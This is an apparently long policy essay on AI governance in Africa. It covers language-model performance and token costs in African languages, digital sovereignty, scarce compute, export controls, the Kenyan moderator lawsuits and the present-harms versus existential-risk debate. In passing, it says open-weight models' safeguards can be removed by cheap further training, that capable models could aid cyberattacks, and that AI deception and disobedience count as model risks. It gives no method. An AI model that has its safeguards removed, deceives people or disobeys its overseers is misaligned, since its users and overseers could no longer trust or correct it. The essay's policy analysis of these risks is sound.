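Iluobe and Selvan also object that governments didn't set these priorities entirely by themselves. They cite Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, who found that large technology firms influence which issues governments treat as important. That research concerns technology firms' power over policy in general, so it can't establish whether they influenced priorities in Abuja or Addis Ababa.

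Companies have promoted the growth forecasts. Google's director for West Africa gave the $1.5 trillion figure at the Nigerian Economic Summit, according to Ecofin Agency's *AI Could Add $1.5 Trillion to Africa's GDP by 2030* (2024). SAP (2025), a German software company, also published the figure, but included the 10 per cent condition. Leadership reports that Microsoft Africa's government affairs director told journalists at a Microsoft training course that Africa could generate $1.2 trillion, a 5.6 per cent increase in its GDP. Those are PwC's figures for Africa, Oceania and much of Asia combined.

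Donors are more directly involved in the policy. UNESCO gave the AU technical support in preparing the Continental Strategy. Canadian and Swedish agencies have funded an observatory on responsible AI and a programme that builds AI for development problems. Germany's development agency provides training and advice. In February 2026 UNDP and two Ethiopian partners opened a research facility inside Ethiopia's AI institute, according to UNDP's *Ethiopia Launches an AI UniPod* (2026).

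None of this proves that outsiders made safety a lower priority. The AU was already calling AI a route to industrial growth in 2017, and African governments knew that young people want jobs without Microsoft telling them. The $1.5 trillion figure seems to have started with a UN official, and companies then spread it. Donors have also supported work on safety, with Canadian and British development money paying for AI4D's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. Outside influence is easiest to see in the numbers that governments quote and the projects they can afford. If aid keeps falling, more of that influence will probably come from companies selling AI.

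## What are local-language data and digital sovereignty meant to achieve?

African governments have two main ways to get better terms from the companies that sell them AI. They can help make AI work in the languages their people speak, which requires local-language data. They can also increase their *digital sovereignty*, a state's ability to decide who owns, uses and governs the data, infrastructure and AI systems within its borders.

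### Why models do worse in African languages

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across billions of documents, so it does best in languages that are common in those documents. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) examines FineWeb2, a large collection of web text used to train models. Russian accounts for 13.3 per cent of the non-English documents, and all African languages together account for less than 0.5 per cent.

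Researchers call a language with so little text *low-resource*. Azime and colleagues compared the amount of text in each of 14 African languages with the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, in that language. The rank correlation was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. They note that 14 languages is a small sample.

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into pieces, or *tokens*, from a fixed vocabulary. Strings that were common in the text used to build that vocabulary get their own token, and rare ones are split into several. An ordinary English word is often a single token, while an Amharic word may become nine.

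This matters because companies charge by the token. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) counts the tokens in professional translations of the same sentences. The table uses its counts for GPT-5's tokeniser to estimate what a customer would pay to send 1,000 words and get 1,000 words back, at the paper's prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

| Language | Tokens per word | Tokens in 1,000 words | Cost of the exchange |
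|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.22 | 1,220 | 1.5 cents |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 1,870 | 2.3 cents |
| Yoruba | 2.26 | 2,260 | 2.8 cents |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 8,970 | 11.2 cents |

A million exchanges a month costs about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. Answers in Amharic also take longer, because the model writes one token at a time and Amharic needs more tokens. The model can process only about 14,000 Amharic words at once, compared with 105,000 English words.

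The real cost gap is probably smaller for Amharic. Somide compares the cost of 1,000 words in each language, which assumes that they have the same content. But one Amharic word often expresses what takes several words in English. If 700 Amharic words had the same content as 1,000 English ones (an invented figure), Amharic would cost about five times as much as English rather than seven.

It is less clear that splitting words makes models less accurate. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on multiple-choice questions in five subjects and 16 African languages. In all 50 pairings of a model with a subject, accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word, but only 12 of these results remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage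 points.

Somide looked for the same pattern in GPT-4o's scores across 15 languages and found none. Wolof needs only 1.85 tokens per word, but GPT-4o averaged 37 per cent in it, against 59 per cent in Amharic. He thinks the amount of training text explains this, since Amharic news and religious writing are fairly well represented online. Lundin and colleagues also accept that they can't separate the effect of tokens from that of scarce text. It is therefore well established that extra tokens raise costs, but not that they directly reduce accuracy.

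### How accurate are they now?

AfroBench-Lite tests models on seven tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and translation, in 14 African languages such as Swahili, Hausa, Amharic and Wolof. Azime and colleagues report these average scores, among others:

| Model | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.5 | 52.6 |
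| Lugha-Llama 8B | 31.3 | 21.0 |

These models are all old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones do much better. In one set of fact-checking results from *AfrIFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 83 in English and averaged 79 across ten African languages. In another set, it scored 88 in English and averaged 83 across the African languages. Its lowest score was in Wolof both times, at 74 and 77.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from September, reports an average of 94.0 per cent on Global MMLU, a general-knowledge test in 42 languages. It doesn't give a separate score for each language, but the average limits how low the African scores can be. Nine of the 42 languages are from sub-Saharan Africa, and if the other 33 averaged 95 per cent, those nine averaged about 90.

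The cheaper models that a small African company can afford can perform much worse in African languages than large models do. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page reports each model's score in a language as a percentage of its score in English. In Yoruba, the large Claude Opus 4.1 reached 80.3 per cent and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 only 52.7 per cent. In Spanish, the two were less than two points apart.

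### Who collects the data, and on what terms

Masakhane, a grassroots network of African language researchers, has built many of the datasets in this field. All four authors of the readiness report belong to it. One of its early lessons was that a little good data helps a lot when a model already exists to build on. Its researchers called their 2022 paper on news translation *A few thousand translations go a long way!*

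Speech matters as much as text, because many people seldom write the language they speak at home. African Next Voices, a project with funding from the Gates Foundation, has recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Smaller efforts include Nkowaokwu for Igbo, which Azime and colleagues describe as promising but at an early stage.

The African Union wants governments to open more public data, such as maps and transport records. It also recommends regional data pools, in which several countries combine their data on a subject such as climate.

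Companies can use open data without paying the people whose language it records. The Creative Commons licence for FLORES-200+, the set of translations that Somide used, lets a company in California use the data for free if it credits the source and shares any adaptation on the same terms. Lawyers at the University of Pretoria drafted the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence as an alternative. It lets people in developing countries use the data freely but requires users elsewhere to agree on some benefit for the community that supplied it. The idea is sensible, but a village association would struggle to prove that a company had trained a model on its recordings.

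### Control over data, machines and models

"Sovereignty" can refer to at least three things here, and a country can have one without the others.

Control over data means deciding who may collect it, where it is kept and how it is used. The African Union (AU) complains that most data on Africans is available to "a handful of companies". It asks governments to address localisation, meaning rules that keep data on servers inside the country, but doesn't specify how strict the rules should be. It also wants data to move more freely between member states, which can conflict with localisation. The AU notes that data sovereignty regulations make it harder for African researchers to use computers abroad.

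Control over infrastructure means owning or governing data centres, networks and chips. The AU wants public and private investment in all three, on a continent with few large data centres.

The AU has the least to offer on control over models, meaning a say in how developers train them, what they refuse to do and when they change. It encourages African firms to find niches in fields such as language processing and semiconductor design, but this industrial policy would give Africans no more say over the foreign models they already use.

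Civil society groups often want communities rather than states to have control. CIPESA (2026), which works on internet policy in East and Southern Africa, published a joint statement by two coalitions it belongs to. The coalitions want communities to have rights over the reuse of their data, even when the data doesn't identify anyone. They also want a shared public computing facility, a "CERN for AI", and global commitments to pay for locally led models in poorer countries.

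### The data colonialism argument

People who speak of *data colonialism* compare today's AI industry to colonial trade, in which colonies supplied raw materials and bought back the goods that factories elsewhere made from them. They argue that Africans now supply data, low-paid labelling work and minerals, then pay foreign companies for the finished product. The coalitions whose work CIPESA published call this "AI extractivism" and add that rules on trade, tax and intellectual property keep the profits in rich countries.

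The evidence for concentration is good. The coalitions say a few American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of AI data centre capacity, which is close to the UN panel's figure for the two countries' share of leading AI supercomputers. Money is also visibly leaving the continent. African developers pay in dollars, and according to Somide the price of a dollar rose from 900 to about 1,360 naira between January 2024 and June 2026. A Nigerian company's bill for the same service would have risen by about half in naira.

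The evidence that companies get rich on African data is thinner, and the joint statement mostly asserts this without supporting it. African-language text can't be contributing much to models' value if it is less than 0.5 per cent of a major training collection. Advocates often complain both that companies take African languages and that they ignore them, but for most of these languages the second complaint is closer to the truth. The comparison with colonialism works better for labour and minerals, and perhaps for personal data from phones and social media, than for language data. Data can also be copied, unlike copper, so when a company copies an archive of Yoruba radio, the archive keeps its recordings but loses the chance to charge for them.

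### Ethiopia

The right policy depends heavily on which language and which kind of control a government has in mind. In Ethiopia, for example, Abiy Ahmed has called for technological sovereignty, and any policy to achieve it has to work across several widely spoken languages.

Models perform fairly well in Amharic, although most tokenisers handle its script badly. They have been much weaker in Oromo, even though it uses the Latin alphabet and needs only 2.56 tokens per word. On *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79 per cent in Amharic and 51 per cent in Oromo. The gap may be narrowing, since GPT-5.2's scores in the two languages differed by only two to four points on *AfrIFact*.

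Suppose an Ethiopian health service wants a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and advises them where to go. Somide estimates that 200,000 Amharic conversations a month on GPT-5 would cost about $377,000 a year, compared with $51,000 in English. If the service switched to Gemma 4, a Google model that anyone can download, it would use two thirds fewer tokens for Amharic. Gemma's lower price per token would save it even more. Oromo speakers wouldn't benefit in the same way, because Oromo is written in Latin script, and Gemma's tokeniser is on average slightly worse than GPT-5's for African languages in that script. They would gain more from new Oromo text and speech data.

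Running Google's Gemma model on a server in Addis Ababa would keep patients' records in Ethiopia, and Google couldn't withdraw the copy or raise its price. The government would therefore gain control over the data and some control over the infrastructure. But Google would still have chosen the training text, vocabulary and safeguards. Ethiopian engineers could adjust the model, but they couldn't easily find out everything it had learned.

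### What could go wrong

Storing data inside the country protects citizens from foreign companies, but it also puts the data within reach of the police and can expose citizens to their own government, especially where courts are weak. The coalitions behind the July statement seem aware of this risk, since they also want a moratorium on remote biometric recognition, social scoring and spyware. A data protection law that binds the state would protect privacy more than a rule about where data is stored.

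Sovereignty projects can also become a means of patronage. A national data centre is a large contract, and a minister can justify almost any choice of supplier on national security grounds. Public scrutiny may be weak. Most of the native speakers and technologists who answered a questionnaire from Azime and colleagues were unsure or unaware of their country's AI strategy, investments or rules.

Some dependence on foreign technology would remain. A locally owned data centre would still run on imported chips, and many "African" models are built on foreign ones. The AfriqueLLM models, for example, are versions of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen trained further on African languages. The coalitions note that even open models often need a private company's systems to host and distribute them.

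Small models may not keep up either. Lugha-Llama, which was adapted for African languages, scored 21 on AfroBench-Lite, 46 points below GPT-4.1. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), models adapted for African languages were worse than their base models at teaching those languages to English speakers, perhaps because the lessons were mostly in English. *AfrIFact* is more encouraging. AfriqueQwen-14B's average score on health claims in African languages rose from 34 with no worked examples to 77 with three. Without examples, it seems to have given the same answer nearly every time.

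A small model can be useful without beating a frontier one. Cohere Labs Community's *NILEAGI-SUB* uses 2,569 Swahili school questions to test models chosen because they can run on a single workstation. A school with a poor internet connection might prefer a mediocre tutor that works every day to a better one that depends on the connection. But as frontier models improve in Swahili and Hausa without any action by African governments, accuracy becomes a weaker reason to build national models, and cost, privacy and control are better ones.

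### The same data for safety tests

Testers can't check a model in Igbo without Igbo questions and people who can judge the answers. Translating English tests with software is cheaper, but it works worst in the languages with the least data. Of the more than 2,000 languages on the continent, Azime and colleagues rate 15 "fully ready" for safety tests, including Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba and Igbo. They rate ten more "mostly ready" and 33 "emerging". The ratings measure the resources available for testing, not how safe models are in each language. They also count whether a country has an AI policy, which is of little use to a tester.

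Frontier developers have begun to take an interest in testing models in more languages. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), tests of whether models can help with advanced cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English. In February 2026, the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognised the need for tests in under-represented languages. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) recommends giving researchers in poorly served regions more computing power for this work.

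An Igbo speaker who corrects a health chatbot's language could do the same for a safety test. If the test is about pathogens, the developer would also need a biologist.

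## Does a shortage of computing power make frontier rules irrelevant?

California's frontier law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and no African company does that. Most of the best-known African models are foreign models with some extra training. If Kenya adopted the same law, there would be nobody to apply it to. An African minister could reasonably conclude that frontier rules are for the United States and China.

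The minister is mostly right about rules for training. But frontier policy covers more than training, and a country can be harmed by a model it could not have built itself.

### How much computing power is there?

Estimates of Africa's share of world computing capacity vary because they count different things. The Africa Data Centres Association, an industry body, counts the electrical load of the computers in data centres. It put the active load at 360 megawatts in February, with 238 under construction and 656 planned, according to Radio Algérie's *Africa on Track to Triple Its Data Center Capacity by 2030* (2026). Even if companies build all of these projects, Africa's share will stay at or below 0.6 per cent, because other regions are building too. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, compares the continent's projected capacity in 2030 to that of one large American AI campus.

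*Despite Infrastructure Growth, Africa Accounts for Less Than 1% of Global Compute* (Okonji, 2026) reports a higher figure of 500 to 600 megawatts from the research firm Xalam Analytics. The firm may be counting the power the sites could supply rather than what their machines draw. *Priorities for Africa* (Tombe and Kilungu, 2026) gives Africa 2 per cent of the world's data centres, which seems to be a count of buildings regardless of size.

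Much of this capacity stores bank records and runs websites. The most relevant figure here is Africa's share of AI computing, which Xalam puts at roughly 0.2 per cent, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global ‘compute’ gap*.

Individual African researchers have very little computing power. An essay from Brookings cites a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for machine learning competitions. Only 1 per cent had a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that does most AI work, on their own premises. Another 4 per cent rented GPUs online, and most of that group could afford no more than $1,000 a month. The other 95 per cent used ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits. The survey predates the Cape Town facility described below, so access may have improved.

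### Chips promised and chips running

| Project | Promised | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cassava, Cape Town | About 3,000 GPUs | More than 2,000 running |
| Cassava, five countries | 12,000 GPUs, with 40,000 hoped for by 2030 | Cape Town running, other countries planned |
| Stratos Lab, South Africa | More than 400 GPUs | Announced in August |
| Cassava and Vodafone, Egypt | 20 megawatts, later 200 | No construction milestones reported |
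| Nexus, near Casablanca | 500 megawatts eventually | 20-megawatt centre in early design |
| Microsoft and G42, Kenya | $1 billion data centre | Stalled |

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, has made the most progress. According to Techpoint Africa, it planned to start in South Africa by June 2025. *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy sign $1bn deal for Egypt AI data centre* (Williams, 2026) reports that it began installing chips only in March 2026. The Common Sense's *Nvidia Stakes Its Claim in Africa's AI Future with Cassava Technologies* puts the initial plan at about 3,000 GPUs. *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs* (Bannier, 2026) reports that the Cape Town site had more than 2,000 by November.

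Demand for the chips is high. The site is already full, and Cassava is trying to raise up to $1 billion, mostly for more chips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026).

Morocco has the most ambitious plan, the 500-megawatt Nexus site, which would draw more power than all the African data centres in the industry association's current count combined. Badel reports in *Nvidia zet zwaar in op Marokko met twee AI-projecten* that the initial budget is $1.2 billion. But engineers are now designing a 20-megawatt centre near Casablanca, apparently as part of the same project, according to Daoudi (2026) in *FiveNines Group Leads Development of 20MW AI Data Center Near Casablanca*.

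Kenya shows how such plans fail. President William Ruto blamed the Microsoft project's trouble on a lack of electricity, saying that "one data centre requires 1,000 megawatts, and Kenya has 3,000 megawatts" (Tech Labari's *Kenya’s $1 Billion Data Center Project Stalls*). He said switching it on would mean cutting off half the country, though his figures imply a third. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* gives a different explanation, though both could be true. Microsoft wanted Kenyan public bodies to guarantee that they would buy a certain amount of computing capacity each year, and the government wouldn't commit to as much as the company asked.

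### How long would a frontier model take to train?

A simple formula gives a rough answer:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second for each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100 per cent, partly because chips have to wait for results from one another.

Suppose a facility has 3,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second (about the speed of Nvidia's H100), and uses 40 per cent of that capacity. Together the chips perform 1.2 × 10^18 useful operations a second. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk when its training takes more than 10^25 operations, which this facility could perform in about 96 days. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would take ten times as long.

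The same assumptions give these times for Cassava's real and planned chips:

| Chips | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (Cape Town now) | 145 days | 1,447 days |
| 3,000 (the example above) | 96 days | 965 days |
| 12,000 (planned in five countries) | 24 days | 241 days |
| 40,000 (hoped for by 2030) | 7 days | 72 days |

Chips twice as fast would halve every figure, but advertised speeds can mislead. Moyo (2026) reports in *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* that the 400-odd chips in the Stratos Lab project should deliver 7.2 × 10^18 operations a second. That works out to about 18 times the speed per chip assumed here, and it almost certainly refers to very low-precision arithmetic, which is better suited to running a model than to training one. The last two rows of the table are optimistic because they treat chips in several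 countries as a single machine. Chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, and distance slows them down.

A shortage of chips doesn't quite put the European threshold out of reach. A training run in Cape Town could reach it in five months, but Cassava would have to turn away every other customer from a full site. Developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments and failed attempts before the final run, and they need engineers who have done this work before, who are scarce everywhere.

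A grid that can easily support the 2,000 GPUs now in Cape Town may be unable to support 40,000. Boyd Chislett, who runs Cassava's data centre business, told a conference that 40,000 GPUs would need more than 100 megawatts, according to Bannier. That is about 2.5 kilowatts each, so the Cape Town GPUs need only around five megawatts.

The calculation could also overstate how far African developers are from the frontier. Training methods keep improving, so capable models may now need less compute than the thresholds imply. If a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only a tenth as many, training it in Cape Town would take five months instead of four years. California's law would then not cover that model, wherever it was trained.

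### People can be exposed to a model they didn't train

A better reply to the minister is that using a frontier model exposes a country to its risks, even if the model was trained elsewhere. Someone in Lagos with a phone can use a model that a company trained in California. The company can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but it can also withdraw the service, and Nigerian officials have little say in these decisions.

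Anyone can run a copy of an *open-weight* model, such as Google's Gemma, because the developer publishes its weights. Cassava said in October that it was hosting Nvidia's open Nemotron models on local servers (Gibson, 2026, *Cassava scales its AI offerings*). The developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with their copies or recall them. Someone with the right skills can also remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

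Altering a model through extra training takes far less computing power than building it did. If the extra training needed 10^21 operations (an invented figure), eight chips like those in the example would finish in under four days. A shortage of chips may stop a group in Nairobi from building a frontier model, but it won't stop them from altering one. Most of the Zindi data scientists would struggle to run a large model on a laptop, but a criminal with some money can rent chips abroad.

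Open models help safety researchers too, although companies still decide what to release and to whom. According to Sienka Dounia, an African alignment researcher cited in the Brookings essay, requests for access to models often meet with scepticism.

An AI-assisted attack can harm organizations that don't use AI. An attacker in any country could use a capable model to look for flaws in a Ghanaian bank's software, write code that exploits them and draft a convincing email to the bank's staff. They could do the same to a power company or a tax office. Public services that do use AI may have more weak points. In CircleID's *Africa Is Adopting AI but Who Is Governing the Risks?*, the cybersecurity consultant Abubakari Saddiq Adams notes that these services may depend on cloud systems, outside models and training data that the government doesn't control.

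A documented case of manipulation comes from Kenya, where networks of social media accounts promoted pro-government hashtags during protests against a tax bill in June and July 2024. According to Tombe and Kilungu, many of the accounts were new, and they posted duplicate text and AI-generated images within minutes of one another. Some used AI-generated portraits of young Africans as profile pictures. Others shared fake images of protesters with Russian flags to suggest foreign meddling. Tombe and Kilungu blame the state for the campaign, but a fake video of President Ruto admitting failure also went viral.

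None of this required a Kenyan model. The case is weak evidence of how well a bank or power company would withstand a serious attack, which would take more capable tools. But those tools could reach Kenya in the same way.

### Washington and Beijing already decide who gets what

Even if African governments have no frontier rules, other countries' rules affect what Africans can use. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule for advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Brookings notes that it exempted 18 close allies, none of them African.

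Most other countries were also limited to the equivalent of roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs each up to 2027. All 40,000 chips Cassava hopes for would have fitted under one country's limit, so licensing was probably the bigger worry. Brookings doubted that African governments could meet the security conditions and suggested that their many technology deals with China might count against them.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so none of this was tested. African governments had little influence over the rule's introduction or withdrawal.

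China published its own draft controls in October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, according to the news site AsiaOne. They would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when people abroad use it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already released as open source would be exempt, so a Kenyan start-up that has downloaded one of Alibaba's Qwen models would probably be unaffected. An Ethiopian ministry might need Beijing's permission to run a restricted Chinese model on a server in Addis Ababa, even though advocates of digital sovereignty recommend local hosting.

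The American rule didn't restrict published weights either. Open-weight models therefore offer the most dependable access for now, as long as companies keep releasing them.

### Rules for a country without frontier developers

Procurement is probably the best place to start, because a government that can't regulate a foreign developer can still refuse to sign a contract. A health ministry could require a chatbot supplier to name the underlying model, give notice before changing it and report serious failures. Adams asks who approves an AI system, who evaluates and monitors it, and who is responsible when it goes wrong, and officials can settle these questions before they pay for a system.

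Incident reporting also needs a local rule. California's law requires developers to report incidents to the state's emergency services office, which is of little use to a hospital in Kampala. Uganda could require hospitals, banks and phone companies to tell a national cybersecurity team when an AI system causes serious harm or when they suspect an AI-assisted attack.

Governments can improve cyber defence largely without an AI law. Up-to-date software, offline backups and practice at restoring services help against attackers whether or not they use AI, so the spending is easy to justify to a finance minister who doubts the more dramatic forecasts about AI.

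Liability is harder to enforce against a developer with no assets in the country. A patient who follows bad advice from a chatbot can sue the local clinic, but would struggle to collect from the developer. Lawmakers could make the local supplier pay first and then recover the money from the developer under their contract. But this might ruin a small African company over a fault it could not have detected, so it would make sense to limit its liability to what it could have controlled.

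These rules also need enforcing, and Tombe and Kilungu recommend national bodies to oversee AI. But if they are right about who was behind the fake accounts in Kenya, a body that answers to a minister would be badly placed to investigate.

A short rule on training might still be worth putting into law. South Africa could require anyone planning a training run of more than 10^25 operations to notify a regulator. Probably nobody would have to do so next year, but 12,000 chips on one site could pass the threshold in less than a month.

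## Should present harms come before existential risk?

Several scholars from Africa, or of African descent, argue that AI rules should first address the harms AI already causes people, and some of them think talk of human extinction gets in the way. This differs from putting development first, since a minister who wants investment in AI may see a lawsuit over working conditions as a nuisance. Something like this seems to have happened in Kenya.

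### The content moderators in Nairobi

Daniel Motaung moved from South Africa to Nairobi in 2019 to work for Sama, a company that reviewed Facebook posts for Meta. According to legal filings summarised in BHRRC's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*, Sama advertised these jobs under titles such as "call centre agents" and didn't warn applicants that they would see disturbing content. Motaung developed post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression, and his epilepsy returned. He tried to form a union, and Sama fired him soon afterwards. The company says he had bullied and coerced colleagues.

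Other moderators told the Associated Press that they watched horrific material for eight hours a day and earned $414 a month, according to Newsday. At 22 working days a month, that is about $2.35 an hour. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) reports that a former university science teacher it calls Wabe began seeing his friends' faces in the shadows a few weeks into the job.

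Sama also did work for OpenAI, which Perrigo (2023) investigated in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*. Workers labelled graphic descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a content filter for ChatGPT. The lowest paid took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, according to BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023).

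Motaung sued Meta and Sama in May 2022. He wants compensation, and the same health care and pay scale for outsourced moderators as for Meta's own staff. In 2023 Meta closed the Nairobi operation, and more than 180 other moderators sued over their dismissal. They allege that Meta told its next contractor not to hire them.

Meta replied that it had no base in Kenya and had never employed the moderators. Kenyan judges rejected both arguments, and one called Meta the "true employer", partly because the moderators worked in Facebook's software. Mediation failed, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal let both cases proceed, according to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* (2026).

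The cases are still moving slowly. In April 2026 the labour court summoned a Meta director for cross-examination about her written evidence, which the moderators call misleading (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). Four and a half years after Motaung sued, no court seems to have ruled on his main claims. Thirty former moderators are also suing for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November a Kenyan campaign group, The Oversight Lab, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026).

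*Inside Kenya’s Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Meta's contractor took the dispute to Kenya's president. The government has outsourcing jobs to protect. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended another contract (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). In *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, the labour rights group Equidem accuses Meta of evading accountability and lobbying Kenya to change its laws, but doesn't name the laws.

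Another lawsuit against Meta concerns deaths, including that of Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor. Gunmen killed him outside his home in November 2021, during the Tigray war, about three weeks after a viral Facebook post linked him to the Tigrayan side. His son and two other petitioners argue that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred during the war. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, reports that the court scheduled a hearing for 12 November on whether to admit new evidence. She argues that Kenya's government has in effect sided with Meta.

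Present harms can therefore be very large. Many estimates put the war's death toll in the hundreds of thousands. The petitioners still have to prove that Facebook's ranking caused any of those deaths, but if it caused even a tenth of one per cent of them, that would be more than the 50 deaths in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

### What the critics think of existential risk

Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, is the most hostile critic. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at nearly all intellectual work. They trace much of the motivation for building AGI to a group of ideologies with roots in Anglo-American eugenics, including longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. They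 argue that the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible. Many people who fear extinction would welcome this, because not building AGI avoids the risk of losing control of it. The historical argument is weaker, because a forecast can be right even if the ideas behind it have an objectionable history.

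Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, and Jelle van Dijk made a version of the distraction argument in *Robot Rights? Let's Talk about Human Welfare Instead* (2020). They call robot rights a first-world problem that takes attention from biased machines, exploited workers and lost privacy. The argument applies less well to extinction risk, because people could die if that risk is neglected, whereas neglecting robot rights does robots no harm if they can't have rights.

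In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023), the Ghanaian-American computer scientist Joy Buolamwini argues that existing AI systems are more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real". A false facial recognition match that leads to a wrongful arrest deserves attention. But being real doesn't make a harm bigger, and a huge disaster can be worth preventing even if it is unlikely.

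Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa, who sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, accepts that frontier dangers are "legitimate concerns". *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) separates *model risk* from *deployment risk*. Model risk comes from what a system can do, such as deception or help with biological weapons. Deployment risk comes from how and where people use the system, such as a credit score that shuts out informal workers or a welfare system with no appeal.

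Suppose a hospital in Ethiopia adopts a foreign chatbot. A test for model risk might check whether it will explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, while a test for deployment risk would check its medical advice in Oromo and whether a patient could complain to anyone about a mistake. A chatbot that passed the first test could still kill someone with a bad translation. Orembo notes that the UN's scientific panel found machines translating "antibiotics" as "insecticides".

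She also points out that safety rules often depend on other institutions. A company's transparency report can protect people if regulators, courts and journalists act on it, but it may change nothing in a country where they can't. This is a good argument against simply copying California's law.

Orembo's distinction is harder to apply to the worst dangers, though. Even a biological attack depends partly on deployment, including who can get an account and whether laboratory suppliers check their customers. She also calls deployment risks "existential" because of their "slow violence". Losing access to credit can ruin a family, but using "existential" for both that and human extinction makes them harder to compare.

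Rachel Adams, known for her work on AI and global inequality, heads the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa. According to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, the centre's definition of AI safety includes existential risks as well as ethical, economic and environmental ones. This puts the centre closer to Orembo's position than to Gebru's.

### Four claims about existential-risk talk

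Critics often run together four claims that need different evidence:

| Claim about existential-risk talk | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It distracts from real harm | People or institutions exposed to it do less about present harms | Concern and spending on present harms hold steady or rise |
| It serves the companies that voice it | They win lighter rules or more investment because of it | It brings them costly rules |
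| It rests on weak evidence | More capable models keep showing no dangerous abilities or disobedience | Tests and incidents show early forms of the danger |
| It takes the future of the powerful for humanity's | Definitions and budgets leave out disasters confined to poor countries | They give those disasters equal weight |

### Does it distract?

BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) describes the worry that people may stop caring about privacy and misinformation because these problems look trivial next to the end of humanity.

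The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms, in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more to begin with.

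The study didn't survey any African country. How an adult in Ohio responds to headlines also tells us little about a ministry in Nairobi with three people working on AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result doesn't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

The evidence on whether existential risk distracts institutions from present harms is mixed. The latest International AI Safety Report left bias and privacy to other bodies, which partly fits the distraction claim. The EU's AI Act, finished in 2024 after a year of headlines about extinction, also regulates hiring software and biometric identification. That is only weak evidence against the claim, since the first draft dates from 2021, before those headlines.

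African policy contains hardly any discussion of existential risk that could distract from present harms. The African Union's strategy mentions the subject once in 63 pages. If Kenya has failed its content moderators, competition for outsourcing contracts is a much more likely reason than fear of rogue AI.

### Does it serve the companies?

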